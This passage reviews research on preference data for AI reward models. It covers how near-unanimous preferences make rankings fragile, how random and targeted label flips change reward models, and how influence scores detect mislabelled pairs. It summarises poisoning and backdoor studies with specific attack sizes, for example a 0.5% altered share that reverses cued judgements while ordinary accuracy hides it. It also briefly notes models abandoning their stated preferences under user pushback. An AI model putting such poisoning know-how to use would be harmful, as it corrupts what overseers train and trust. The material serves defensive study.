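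- A's score therefore exceeds B's by 0.703, and A beats B with a probability of 0.67.

If a Bradley-Terry model gives A a 0.99 probability of beating C and B a 0.98 probability of beating C, the implied probability that A beats B is about 0.67. If A's probability of beating C falls to 0.98, A and B are equally strong and the implied probability drops to 0.50, so a change of one percentage point has caused a change of 17. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) derives the slope of this relationship, which is about 22 at the starting point. The slope is steep because the logistic function is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, where a tiny difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in score. If all the probabilities were close to 0.5, a one-point change in one of them would change the implied probability by only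 about one point.

If A has won 99 of 100 votes against C, flipping one of those wins leaves A with 98. The influence function overestimates how much this changes A's score. The curvature is only 100 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99, so the estimated change is 1/0.99 = 1.01, while the exact change is 0.70.

This sensitivity arises partly because the data contain little information about how A compares with B. A record of 99 wins in 100 is statistically indistinguishable from 98 in 100, so the implied probability of 0.67 was never reliable. A modest number of direct votes between A and B would give a much better estimate.

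Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in language models by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, and the first and third animals were never compared. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100%. As that share changed, the trained model went from almost never choosing one to almost always choosing it when comparing the first and third animals, sometimes after a small change in the data. Some of the jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

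### From rankings to reward models

The search for influential votes works almost unchanged for a reward model if the developer trains only its last layer, with a penalty on large weights. Preference pairs replace votes, and the reward margin on a probe comparison replaces the gap between A and B. Refitting would again confirm whether a predicted flip occurs. The arithmetic of near-unanimous preferences also applies to any three responses to the same prompt, because the reward model gives each response one score and the margins between them add up.

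When training changes the whole network, refitting without a few pairs can no longer prove that those pairs were responsible for a reversal, because seed noise alone can reverse a narrow margin.

The rankings are also a poor guide to how many pairs it would take to change a reward model. Chatbot Arena has about 900 votes for each score it estimates, and each vote directly affects two scores. A reward model usually has far more weights than training pairs, and it has to score responses that nobody has compared. Training on one pair also changes the scores of other responses that share its features, so the number of pairs needed depends on how many other pairs involve those features.

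A change of order matters less for a reward model than for a leaderboard. Swapping two nearly tied leaders changes which model a leaderboard ranks first, but a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores themselves, and a margin of 0.01 has almost the same effect as one of −0.01. Among thousands of probe comparisons, some margins will be so close to zero that removing almost any training pair reverses them. To show that a few pairs have changed a reward model in a way that matters, researchers would need to find large changes in margins or a consistent shift across a class of comparisons, such as those between concise and padded answers.

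## Can a handful of pairs change what a neural reward model prefers?

A few pairs can hardly change a reward model's average accuracy, because most test comparisons depend on features that thousands of training pairs share. They can have far more effect on how the model judges something that rarely comes up.

### A feature that occurs in three pairs

Suppose that in 3 of 100,000 preference pairs, one response is partly in Welsh and the other isn't. Two annotators preferred the response with Welsh, and one preferred the response without it. As in the earlier example with 100 pairs, the reward model has a single weight w for this feature, and the paired responses differ in no other way. Fitting the model gives σ(w) = 2/3, so w = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The total curvature is 3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/3.

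| Change to one pair | Influence estimate | Exact change in w | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a supporting pair | −(1/3)/(2/3) = −0.5 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Remove the dissenting pair | (2/3)/(2/3) = +1.0 | unlimited | no finite value |
| Flip a supporting pair | −1/(2/3) = −1.5 | −1.386 | −0.693 |
| Flip the dissenting pair | 1/(2/3) = +1.5 | unlimited | no finite value |

Removing one pair can make the model indifferent to Welsh, and flipping one label can reverse its preference. As in the earlier case of five pairs, removing the only pair whose label conflicts with the others leaves no finite best-fitting weight, and the influence function does not predict this.

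A penalty on large weights keeps w finite. If the developer adds 0.05w² to the total loss, w is 0.60 with all three pairs and 2.13 without the dissenting one. Removing that pair raises the model's probability of preferring the response with Welsh from 0.65 to 0.89.

Average accuracy would not reveal this. If Welsh is equally rare in the test data, a set of 10,000 comparisons probably contains none. Even if a topic makes up 1% of the comparisons, a fall in accuracy on it from 90% to 50% lowers the average by only 0.4 percentage points.

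A neural reward model has no separate weight for Welsh. Pretraining and other pairs with similar responses also shape its scores, and in a single pass over the data the three pairs affect only three training steps. One pair therefore probably has a smaller effect than in the example.

But a small difference in how models fit one pair can also become a large difference in what they predict for another. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, where A beats C in 99% of comparisons, one model might learn a probability of 0.9999 and another 0.9801. Both are within one percentage point of the data, but the implied probability that A beats B is 0.995 in the first model and 0.50 in the second.

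### Random errors shrink the margins

Random label errors have a milder effect on common features. If 10% of the labels in the 80-to-20 example flip at random, the supporting share falls from 80% to 74% and w falls from 1.386 to 1.046. The reward margins shrink by about a quarter, but the model still prefers the same responses. w reaches zero only when half of the labels flip.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar pattern in neural reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters by only 0.9 points. Halving that model's average margin required flipping 16% of the labels, while a model with 2 billion parameters required 33%.

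Accuracy fell only slightly, but many individual judgements changed. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model judged 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. About 6% of its judgements must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so their effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes probably came from ordinary variation between training runs.

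The errors also made the model favor long answers more. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped.

The effect of label errors depends on which comparisons they fall on. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, all on close calls, where annotators seem most likely to make mistakes, 40% of the smaller model's judgements changed. The same number of flips changed 23% when they fell on the clearest comparisons and 20% when they were random. Error rates this high may be plausible, since the 50 people Wu recruited agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time.

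Other tests of random errors gave similar results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy fell least on safety comparisons. A random label is right about half the time, so randomizing 25% of the labels is closer to flipping 12% of them than 25%.

*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance when 50% of the preference labels were flipped, and attributes this to the model having to fit contradictory labels. But labels flipped at that rate carry no information about which response is preferred, so a model that still does better than chance must be drawing on something else, such as its pretraining.

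### Targeted changes

Changes that all push in one direction have much larger effects. Three teams made such changes and measured the reward model itself:

- Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, flipped labels to weaken the preference for safe responses. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons.
- *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) studied a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. The reward models had 7 and 13 billion parameters.
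- Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added pairs that favoured positive or negative mentions of a company or group. They trained FLAN-T5 XL, a language model from Google, on comparisons from HH-RLHF and on Stanford Human Preferences, a set based on Reddit votes.

In the table, ordinary accuracy means accuracy on chat comparisons for the Llama models and on unaltered test pairs for the others. The last column gives accuracy on the targeted comparisons, except for FLAN-T5 XL, where it shows how often the model prefers the targeted content to the response people chose.

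| Reward model | Pairs changed | Ordinary accuracy | Targeted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.5% (about 510) | 89.4% → 89.1% | 92.3% → 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 5% (about 5,100) | 89.4% → 91.3% | 92.3% → 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.5% (about 510) | 89.1% → 90.8% | 94.9% → 86.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 5% (about 5,100) | 89.1% → 90.5% | 94.9% → 75.1% |
| Backdoor, 7B | 0.5% (about 210) | 73.1% → 74.5% | 73.3% → 42.5% |
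| Backdoor, 7B | 5% (about 2,100) | 73.1% → 74.4% | 73.3% → 28.2% |
| Backdoor, 13B | 0.5% (about 210) | 76.6% → 75.0% | 76.3% → 45.1% |
| FLAN-T5 XL, HH-RLHF | 4.6% (2,000 added) | 71.8% → 71.8% | 22.2% → 87.8% |
| FLAN-T5 XL, Reddit | 1% (3,500 added) | 72.6% → 72.7% | 64.7% → 89.8% |

Ordinary accuracy changed by less than two points in every row, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the backdoor. With 0.5% of pairs changed, the backdoored models preferred the worse response more than half the time when the cue was present. With 5% changed, the 7-billion-parameter model reversed its judgements almost completely, as its accuracy fell close to the 26.7% that a full reversal of 73.3% would give.

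Shi and colleagues also flipped labels at random for comparison. The smaller model's safety accuracy was 93.2% with 0.5% random flips and 92.8% with 5%, both slightly above the original 92.3%. About 5,100 random flips therefore reduced safety accuracy less than 510 targeted ones. Targeted flips reinforce one another, whereas the effects of random flips are spread over all the features in the data and partly cancel.

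Shi and colleagues also used their method to clean the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal states down into features people can interpret, and identified 32 features related to safety, which they used to give each training pair a safety score. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one, while removing more pairs helped less.

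These gains are not much larger than chance variation. The smaller model's safety accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 93.0% when pairs were removed at random. Removing pairs changed the models far less than flipping them did, even though removal involved eight times as many pairs as the smallest flipping test. The influence formulas predict this difference for pairs that the model already fits well.

The smallest of these changes still involved about 210 pairs, more than a handful. *PoisonBench* (2024) altered between 0.01% and 5% of HH-RLHF, but measured the effect only on language models trained on the data. The logarithm of how often these models produced the targeted content rose linearly with the share of pairs altered. The fitted curves imply that altering 0.01% of the pairs would change that frequency by at most a few percent.

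### DPO at 0.5% and PPO at 4%

Studies that measure only the language model may underestimate how much changed pairs affect the reward model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter language models on 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. They report that changing 0.5% of the pairs was enough to install a backdoor, whereas methods based on PPO need at least 4%. The PPO figure comes from the earlier backdoor study, in which changing 0.5% of the pairs was already enough to reverse most of the reward models' targeted judgements.

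The resistance therefore seems to have come from the reinforcement learning stage. One possible reason is that PPO can reward only responses that the language model writes. If it rarely writes harmful responses, PPO can rarely reinforce them, even when the reward model favours them.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the choice of pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes over the data, when the prompt contained the cue.

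| Pairs changed | Randomly chosen | Deliberately chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 43) | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% (about 212) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 3.43 | 4.24 |

With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed about 4%. The 0.5% figure depends on choosing the pairs deliberately, which the earlier study found did not help with PPO. Even deliberate selection made no difference at 43 pairs, the smallest number that any of these experiments tested.

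Changing the model's behaviour on all prompts, without a cue, took far more pairs. Deliberately chosen changes to 25% of the data had about the same effect as random changes to 50%. This fits the example of the rare feature. Only the altered pairs contain the cue, so the rest of the data doesn't counteract what the model learns about it, whereas a general change in behaviour has to outweigh thousands of ordinary comparisons.

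### Does the number of pairs matter, or their share?

Adding clean data protects against altered pairs only if their effect depends on their share of the training data, which roughly halves when the clean data doubles, rather than on their number. Experiments on other kinds of training data are mixed, with some suggesting that the share matters and others that the number does.

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). About 250 altered documents installed a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were too few. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on example answers, the number of altered examples again mattered more than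 their share of the data.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the opposite when fine-tuning Google's language model Gemma 3 on example answers. A dataset with 2,000 altered examples and 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as one with 4,000 altered and 6,000 clean.

The Bradley-Terry arithmetic suggests that both results could be right, because the fitted weight on a feature depends on how the labels split among the pairs that contain it. Adding a million pairs without Welsh would leave the two-to-one split unchanged, so the weight would stay at 0.693. Adding pairs with Welsh would reduce the influence of the original three. The number of altered pairs should therefore matter when a cue appears only in those pairs, while their share should matter for anything the clean data also cover.

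Depending on how the developer sets the penalty on large weights, the influence of a handful of pairs can depend on their share of the dataset, even when they contain a feature that occurs in no other pairs. Many training programs average the loss over all pairs instead of summing it. If the penalty then stays the same while the dataset grows tenfold, each pair counts for a tenth as much against the penalty.

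For random flips, a larger dataset can make up for a higher error rate. A bound in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) guarantees low error on new comparisons if

√(1 − 2ε) · (N/log N)^(1/4)

exceeds a certain constant, where ε is the share of flipped labels and N is the number of pairs. Apart from the logarithm, N must therefore grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². With 10% flips, the guarantee requires about 1.6 times as many pairs as with perfect labels, and with 30% flips about 6 times as many. At 50%, no amount of data is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may succeed with fewer pairs.

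None of the reward-model experiments above varied the number of altered pairs independently of their share of the dataset. Wu, Shi and colleagues and the backdoor study each altered different shares of a fixed dataset, so the number of altered pairs rose with the share. An experiment could separate their effects by keeping 200 altered pairs fixed while increasing the clean data from 20,000 to 200,000 pairs.

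### How many flips does theory require?

Theoretical work examines how many labels must be flipped to give a model a specified new set of preferences. Most of it assumes that training adjusts only the last layer, so each response's features stay fixed. As derived earlier, flipping a label then changes the gradient by the feature difference φ, whatever the current weights are. The new weights are optimal only if the changes from the flipped labels cancel the original data's gradient at those weights.

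Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, used this to prove a lower limit for DPO. The number of flips must be at least

‖g‖/(2β),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the original loss's gradient at the new weights and β is the strength of the DPO penalty. The formula assumes that no response's feature list is longer than 1, so a single flip can change the gradient by at most 2β.

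The same reasoning applies to the one-weight reward model, where each flip changes the gradient by 1. Suppose we want to make the model indifferent (w = 0) in the example with 80 supporting pairs and 20 dissenting ones. At w = 0, each supporting pair contributes 0.5 to the gradient and each dissenting pair contributes −0.5, so the total is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30. Reaching indifference therefore takes 30 flips, which leave 50 pairs on each side. With 100,000 pairs in the same ratio, it takes 30,000 flips. For the Welsh feature, the gradient at w = 0 is only 0.5, so one flip is more than enough.

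Shifting a model's preference takes more added pairs than flipped labels. In the 80-to-20 example, it would take sixty new dissenting pairs to reach indifference. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower limits on the number of added pairs needed for both RLHF and DPO. According to Yang and colleagues, these limits imply that the number must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

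Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the original language model than RLHF does when the target behaviour is very different from that model's. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which DPO needed fewer altered pairs than PPO. But the theory assumes an attacker who knows the whole training setup and can produce a pair with any desired feature difference, which is a different setting from the one in the experiments.

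In a large dataset, many different sets of label flips can have the same effect. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) derived upper and lower limits on the size of the smallest such set. They show that it can be much smaller than an obvious choice of flips when there are many more pairs than features in the reward model's last layer. In their simulations, this reduction appeared once there were about five pairs per feature. A reward model with more of these features is harder to redirect, as long as the features stay fixed.

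In real language models, Kusaka and colleagues could reduce the number of flips only modestly. They started by flipping 5% of the labels, which made models trained with DPO write longer answers. On HH-RLHF, they could then cut the number of flips by 20 to 30%, which still left more than 5,000. On a safety dataset with 73,907 pairs, the reduction was 8 to 13%. The smaller sets of flips also had less effect. On HH-RLHF, the smallest model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55%.

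These limits also depend on idealised assumptions. Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker adjust each label's probability continuously, and they assume that training finds the exact optimum. If training also changes the earlier layers, several reward models may fit the altered data equally well, and the starting weights and training algorithm determine which one results. The theoretical minimum can then be very small, but Kusaka and colleagues consider it too pessimistic in practice, because training is not guaranteed to produce the model the attacker wants.

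## How well do these methods find mislabelled comparisons?

Influence scores find mislabelled preference pairs more reliably than chance, but they also flag many correctly labelled ones. In the most detailed test on a reward model, a reviewer would have had to read about six correctly labelled pairs for each mislabelled one to catch 80% of the errors, or about 15 when the errors were subtler.

### Errors and honest disagreement

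A pair is mislabelled if careful judges who follow the dataset's instructions would reverse its label. If they would disagree with each other, the pair reflects honest disagreement and neither label is wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences.

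*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of a probable labelling error. The prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen response gives the right number but then adds a long series of further problems and explanations, some of them wrong. The paper's method, which estimates how far to trust each label, gave this one a confidence of about 0.04.

Annotators often disagree honestly about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets. They found disagreement in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They then read a sample of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Answer length was a likely cause in 38% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from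 HelpSteer2, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

It is hard to tell whether a label that favours the longer answer is wrong. The annotator may have picked it without reading either answer, which is an error, or may like detail, which is a preference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But a bias towards length is systematic whether or not it is legitimate, so someone has to decide which answers the reward model should favour before calling such a label wrong.

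### How common are errors?

Preference datasets have no true labels to check against, so researchers count how often a second judge disagrees with the existing labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored both responses with a separate reward model. Wu used 50 people, and Min and colleagues had four annotators judge two random samples of 100 pairs without seeing the labels.

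| Dataset | Second judge | Share contradicting the label |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Cleanlab | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab | 6.1% |
| UltraFeedback and three others | Reward model | 20–30% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Four annotators | 13%, plus 18% ties |
| HH-RLHF, "online" helpfulness | Four annotators | 33%, plus 8% ties |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab | 39% |
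| HH-RLHF | 50 people | 44% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Cleanlab | 48% |

Estimates of the share of mislabelled comparisons depend at least as much on the judge as on the data. They range from 6% to more than 20% for UltraFeedback, and from 13% to 44% for HH-RLHF. An older estimate of 20 to 40%, which Fein and Aranguiz-Dias repeat, falls within the overall range.

The highest Cleanlab figures probably overstate how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 pairs, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate item. A classifier that sees only one response from a pair often can't predict whether that response was labelled chosen or rejected.

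Wu's figure is too high for a different reason, which is that the new judgements also contain errors. If both sets of judgements were equally reliable and erred independently, 56% agreement would mean that each set was wrong about 33% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators reported for HH-RLHF. Both error rates still include honest disagreement.

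The human checks by Min and colleagues come closest to the definition above, because the annotators could declare a tie. But the samples are small, with margins of error of about 7 and 9 percentage points. Two of the four annotators also co-wrote the paper.

Asking annotators to confirm their own labels would miss many errors. In Wu's experiment, participants chose the better of two responses and then had to justify their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly replaced their choice with the response they had rejected. They noticed only 9% of the swaps and often gave reasons for preferring the rejected response. Software can also introduce errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

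### Catching flipped labels

To measure how many errors a detector finds, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually create them. Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In a fifth of them, they made the longer response the chosen one, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. In a second set of 15,000 pairs, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the response that flattered or agreed with the user more, based on sycophancy ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

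They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each set and computed influence scores with DataInf and compressed gradients. The validation set for the length experiment had 2,629 pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response. The validation set for the sycophancy experiment had 171 pairs in which annotators preferred the less sycophantic response. They flagged a pair as suspicious if its influence score exceeded a threshold.

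The table compares influence with four other scores. Model confidence is the probability the reward model assigns to the label. Entropy measures how undecided the model is between the two responses. The last two columns show how many unflipped pairs a detector flags for each flipped pair when it catches 80% of the flips.

| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Good pairs per bad pair, length | Good pairs per bad pair, sycophancy |
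|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 6.0 | 14.7 |
| Model confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 11.4 | 20.2 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 11.9 | 20.7 |
| Distance to k-th nearest validation pair | 0.582 | 0.533 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 12.9 | 21.9 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.500 | 14.2 | 23.0 |

The last two columns follow from the published true negative rates. In the length experiment, 984 labels were wrong, so catching 80% of them means finding 787. At that threshold, the influence method passes 66.4% of the 14,016 correctly labelled pairs and wrongly flags the other 4,709, which is 6.0 for each error found. A reviewer would have to read 37% of the dataset to check every flagged pair. In the sycophancy experiment, the reviewer would have to read 52%.

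The real number of false alarms is somewhat lower. Every original label was counted as correct, but some of the flagged pairs were surely mislabelled from the start.

Length errors are also easy to find without a model. Every flipped label favours the longer response, so flagging all pairs with a longer chosen response catches every flip. If the original labels favour the longer response 57% of the time, as in the validation data, this rule has an AUC of about 0.69. Based on the number of flips, the share in the training data seems closer to 67%, which would lower the AUC to 0.64. Both values are higher than the AUC of every detector in the table except influence. Sycophancy has no such obvious marker, so influence's lower AUC of 0.711 on sycophancy is probably the better guide to how it performs on biases that are hard to measure directly.

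The comparison may understate how well model confidence can identify wrong labels. Min and colleagues also report the accuracy of a reward model trained on the length-biased data, which works out at 47% over the whole validation split. Training on the original labels gave 49%, whereas the FLAN-T5 XL reward model described earlier reached 71.8% on HH-RLHF. If a model ranks pairs no better than chance, its confidence carries little information about which labels are wrong, so a better reward model might narrow the gap.

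Preference labels are also harder to check than labels with an objective answer. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found more than 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, the wrong labels still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correct labels.

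### Comparison with AI judges

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three examples and asked which response in each pair was more helpful. They flagged a pair as suspicious if the answer contradicted its label. At the same false-alarm rate, influence estimates found 5.3 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o did and 25.6 points more than Gemini did. For sycophancy errors, the advantages were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help.

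Far stronger models have since replaced both judges, so these margins are weak evidence about current ones. But a stronger judge may not do much better on this test, because the test treats the original labels as correct. Suppose a judge agrees with the original annotators on 63% of pairs, as HH-RLHF's own researchers did. If the flips are spread evenly over easy and hard pairs, the judge disagrees with 63% of the flipped labels and 37% of the others, which is 8.4 false alarms per flipped label found. A judge that noticed more factual mistakes than the annotators did would agree with them less often and look like a worse detector.

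A language model judge that checks labels should see the two responses without being told which one the annotator preferred, because it may defer to the annotator. Wu tested whether 13 language models would abandon a preference they had just expressed when the user pushed back, and the median rate of giving in was 91%.

### A check on unaltered data

Deliberately flipped labels may be easier or harder to find than natural errors, so Min and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels. In each experiment, they compared the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence scores to 100 random pairs. The same four annotators judged all the pairs.

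| Sample | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Wrong labels were 3.6 times as common among the top pairs as among random ones in the length experiment, and 1.7 times as common in the sycophancy experiment. In one flagged pair, a user asks who to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, while the rejected one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

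This survey is the best evidence that influence scores find real errors in preference data. But it covers only the top 0.7% of each ranking, so it doesn't show what share of all errors the method would find. It also didn't compare the method with any other detector. There might have been just as many errors in the 100 pairs where the model most confidently contradicts the label, or in the 100 where the chosen response is longest relative to the rejected one.

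More than a third of the flagged labels were correct, so automatically deleting every flagged pair would discard many correctly labelled ones. If a developer instead uses the scores to decide which pairs people should read first, the correctly labelled pairs only take up some reading time.

### The validation set decides what counts as an error

The choice of validation set matters more than any other decision in this method. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise validation set with pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer response, the AUC for length errors fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the second ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the first. The scores evidently tracked length rather than answer quality, and the validation set determined whether a preference for the longer or the shorter response counted as wrong.

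A developer therefore has to suspect a particular bias before looking for it. A validation set that mixed short and long winners still detected some of the length errors, but less well than the concise set. A random part of the dataset makes a poor validation set because it is likely to share the dataset's bias.

The set can be small. Performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. An expert could label that many in a day or two.

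But the validation pairs must resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the more helpful response was also the shorter one, the AUC fell to 0.620, almost the same as the 0.616 for model confidence, which needs no validation set. The set was large enough, so the drop must come from the difference in content. HelpSteer2 contains prompts from real ChatGPT users, ranging from single keywords to long instructions, and answers from a newer model. The prompts in HH-RLHF are mostly simple questions. A developer can't assume that a public set of carefully labelled comparisons will work for private data, and is probably better off having an expert relabel a few dozen of the company's own pairs.

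Zhang and colleagues, who studied influence under DPO, argue that because annotators are subjective, the gradient from even a well-matched validation set is an imperfect guide to what people want. They therefore distrust the pairs with the most favourable scores as well as those with the least favourable.

### Correcting the labeller

Wrong labels often share a cause, such as an annotator who gives too much weight to detail. Finding that cause could help identify past errors and prevent future ones. Min and colleagues tested this idea with two simulated labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob.

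The experiment used HelpSteer2, in which people rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated labeller multiplies the four ratings by fixed weights and prefers the response with the higher total. Alice's weights, in that order, are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. One version of Bob has weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If the first of two responses scores one point higher for correctness, the second scores one point higher for verbosity, and their other ratings are equal, Alice prefers the first by 1.04 + 0.33 = 1.37, while Bob prefers the second by 3 − 1.1 = 1.9.

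Alice labels only 432 pairs and Bob labels 8,218. The method then adjusts Bob's weights:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Compute the influence of each of Bob's pairs on the loss over Alice's pairs.
3. Split Bob's pairs at the median score into a helpful half and a harmful half.
4. Find the weighted sum of the four rating differences that best separates the two halves, using a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier).
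5. Use the result as Bob's new weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose from about 73% by an average of 15.8 percentage points across five versions of Bob. The reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points. The cosine between Bob's and Alice's weights, which is 1 when they have the same priorities, rose by 0.45. The two methods based on activation distances made all three measures worse. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough for good results.

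The result shows that influence scores contain information about why two labellers differ, as well as which pairs they disagree on. But it doesn't show that the method would help people, because Alice and Bob use the same ratings and differ only in their weights, whereas real annotators may disagree about whether an answer is correct. Bob also learns from all 8,218 scores at once, which no person could do. Min and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call the experiment a proof of concept.

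If Bob rated the responses in Alice's 432 pairs himself, a logistic regression with four weights could estimate her priorities directly, which may be a simpler way to reach the same goal. The experiment rules this out by assuming that Bob has no ratings for those pairs. Influence would be more useful if nobody could list the criteria in advance, but the last two steps would then need another way to describe what the harmful pairs have in common.

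### Cheaper detectors

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), the largest comparison of cleaning methods for preference data, tested 13 methods on four datasets but left out influence functions. Yeh and Li cleaned each dataset, trained Llama-3-8B on it with DPO, and scored the model's answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods that remove suspicious pairs. The last column gives the cost of cleaning the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF.

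| Pairs removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 | None |
| GPT-4o contradicts the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 | About $350 |
| Lowest average margin across eight models trained on the data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 | Under 16 hours on four H200 processors |
| More than half of six public reward models contradict the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 | Under 6 hours on the same hardware |
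| All six contradict the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 | Under 6 hours on the same hardware |

The majority vote did best on all four datasets. Flipping the flagged labels instead of removing the pairs generally gave worse results.

These scores do not measure how well a method detects errors. Without true labels, Yeh and Li note, they cannot calculate how many errors a method misses or how many good pairs it flags. They read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any details. Removing such pairs may improve training even if their labels are right.

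The majority vote also has an advantage in this comparison, because a reward model scores the results and may favour the same answers as the committee. When GPT-4o instead judged the answers against those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, keeping only the pairs with the most complex prompts beat the majority vote on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

One result suggests that the scores are noisy. The unanimous rule removes only pairs that all six reward models reject. The majority rule removes those pairs and others, so the unanimous rule should be more cautious. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority rule raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone is unlikely to explain this, and the published scores don't include a range across random seeds.

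Yeh and Li say the committee does better than GPT-4o because it is more likely to remove pairs with two equally harmful responses, on which a single judge has to guess. But if the six models guessed independently, at least four would contradict the label only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge, so the explanation works only if the committee's errors are correlated.

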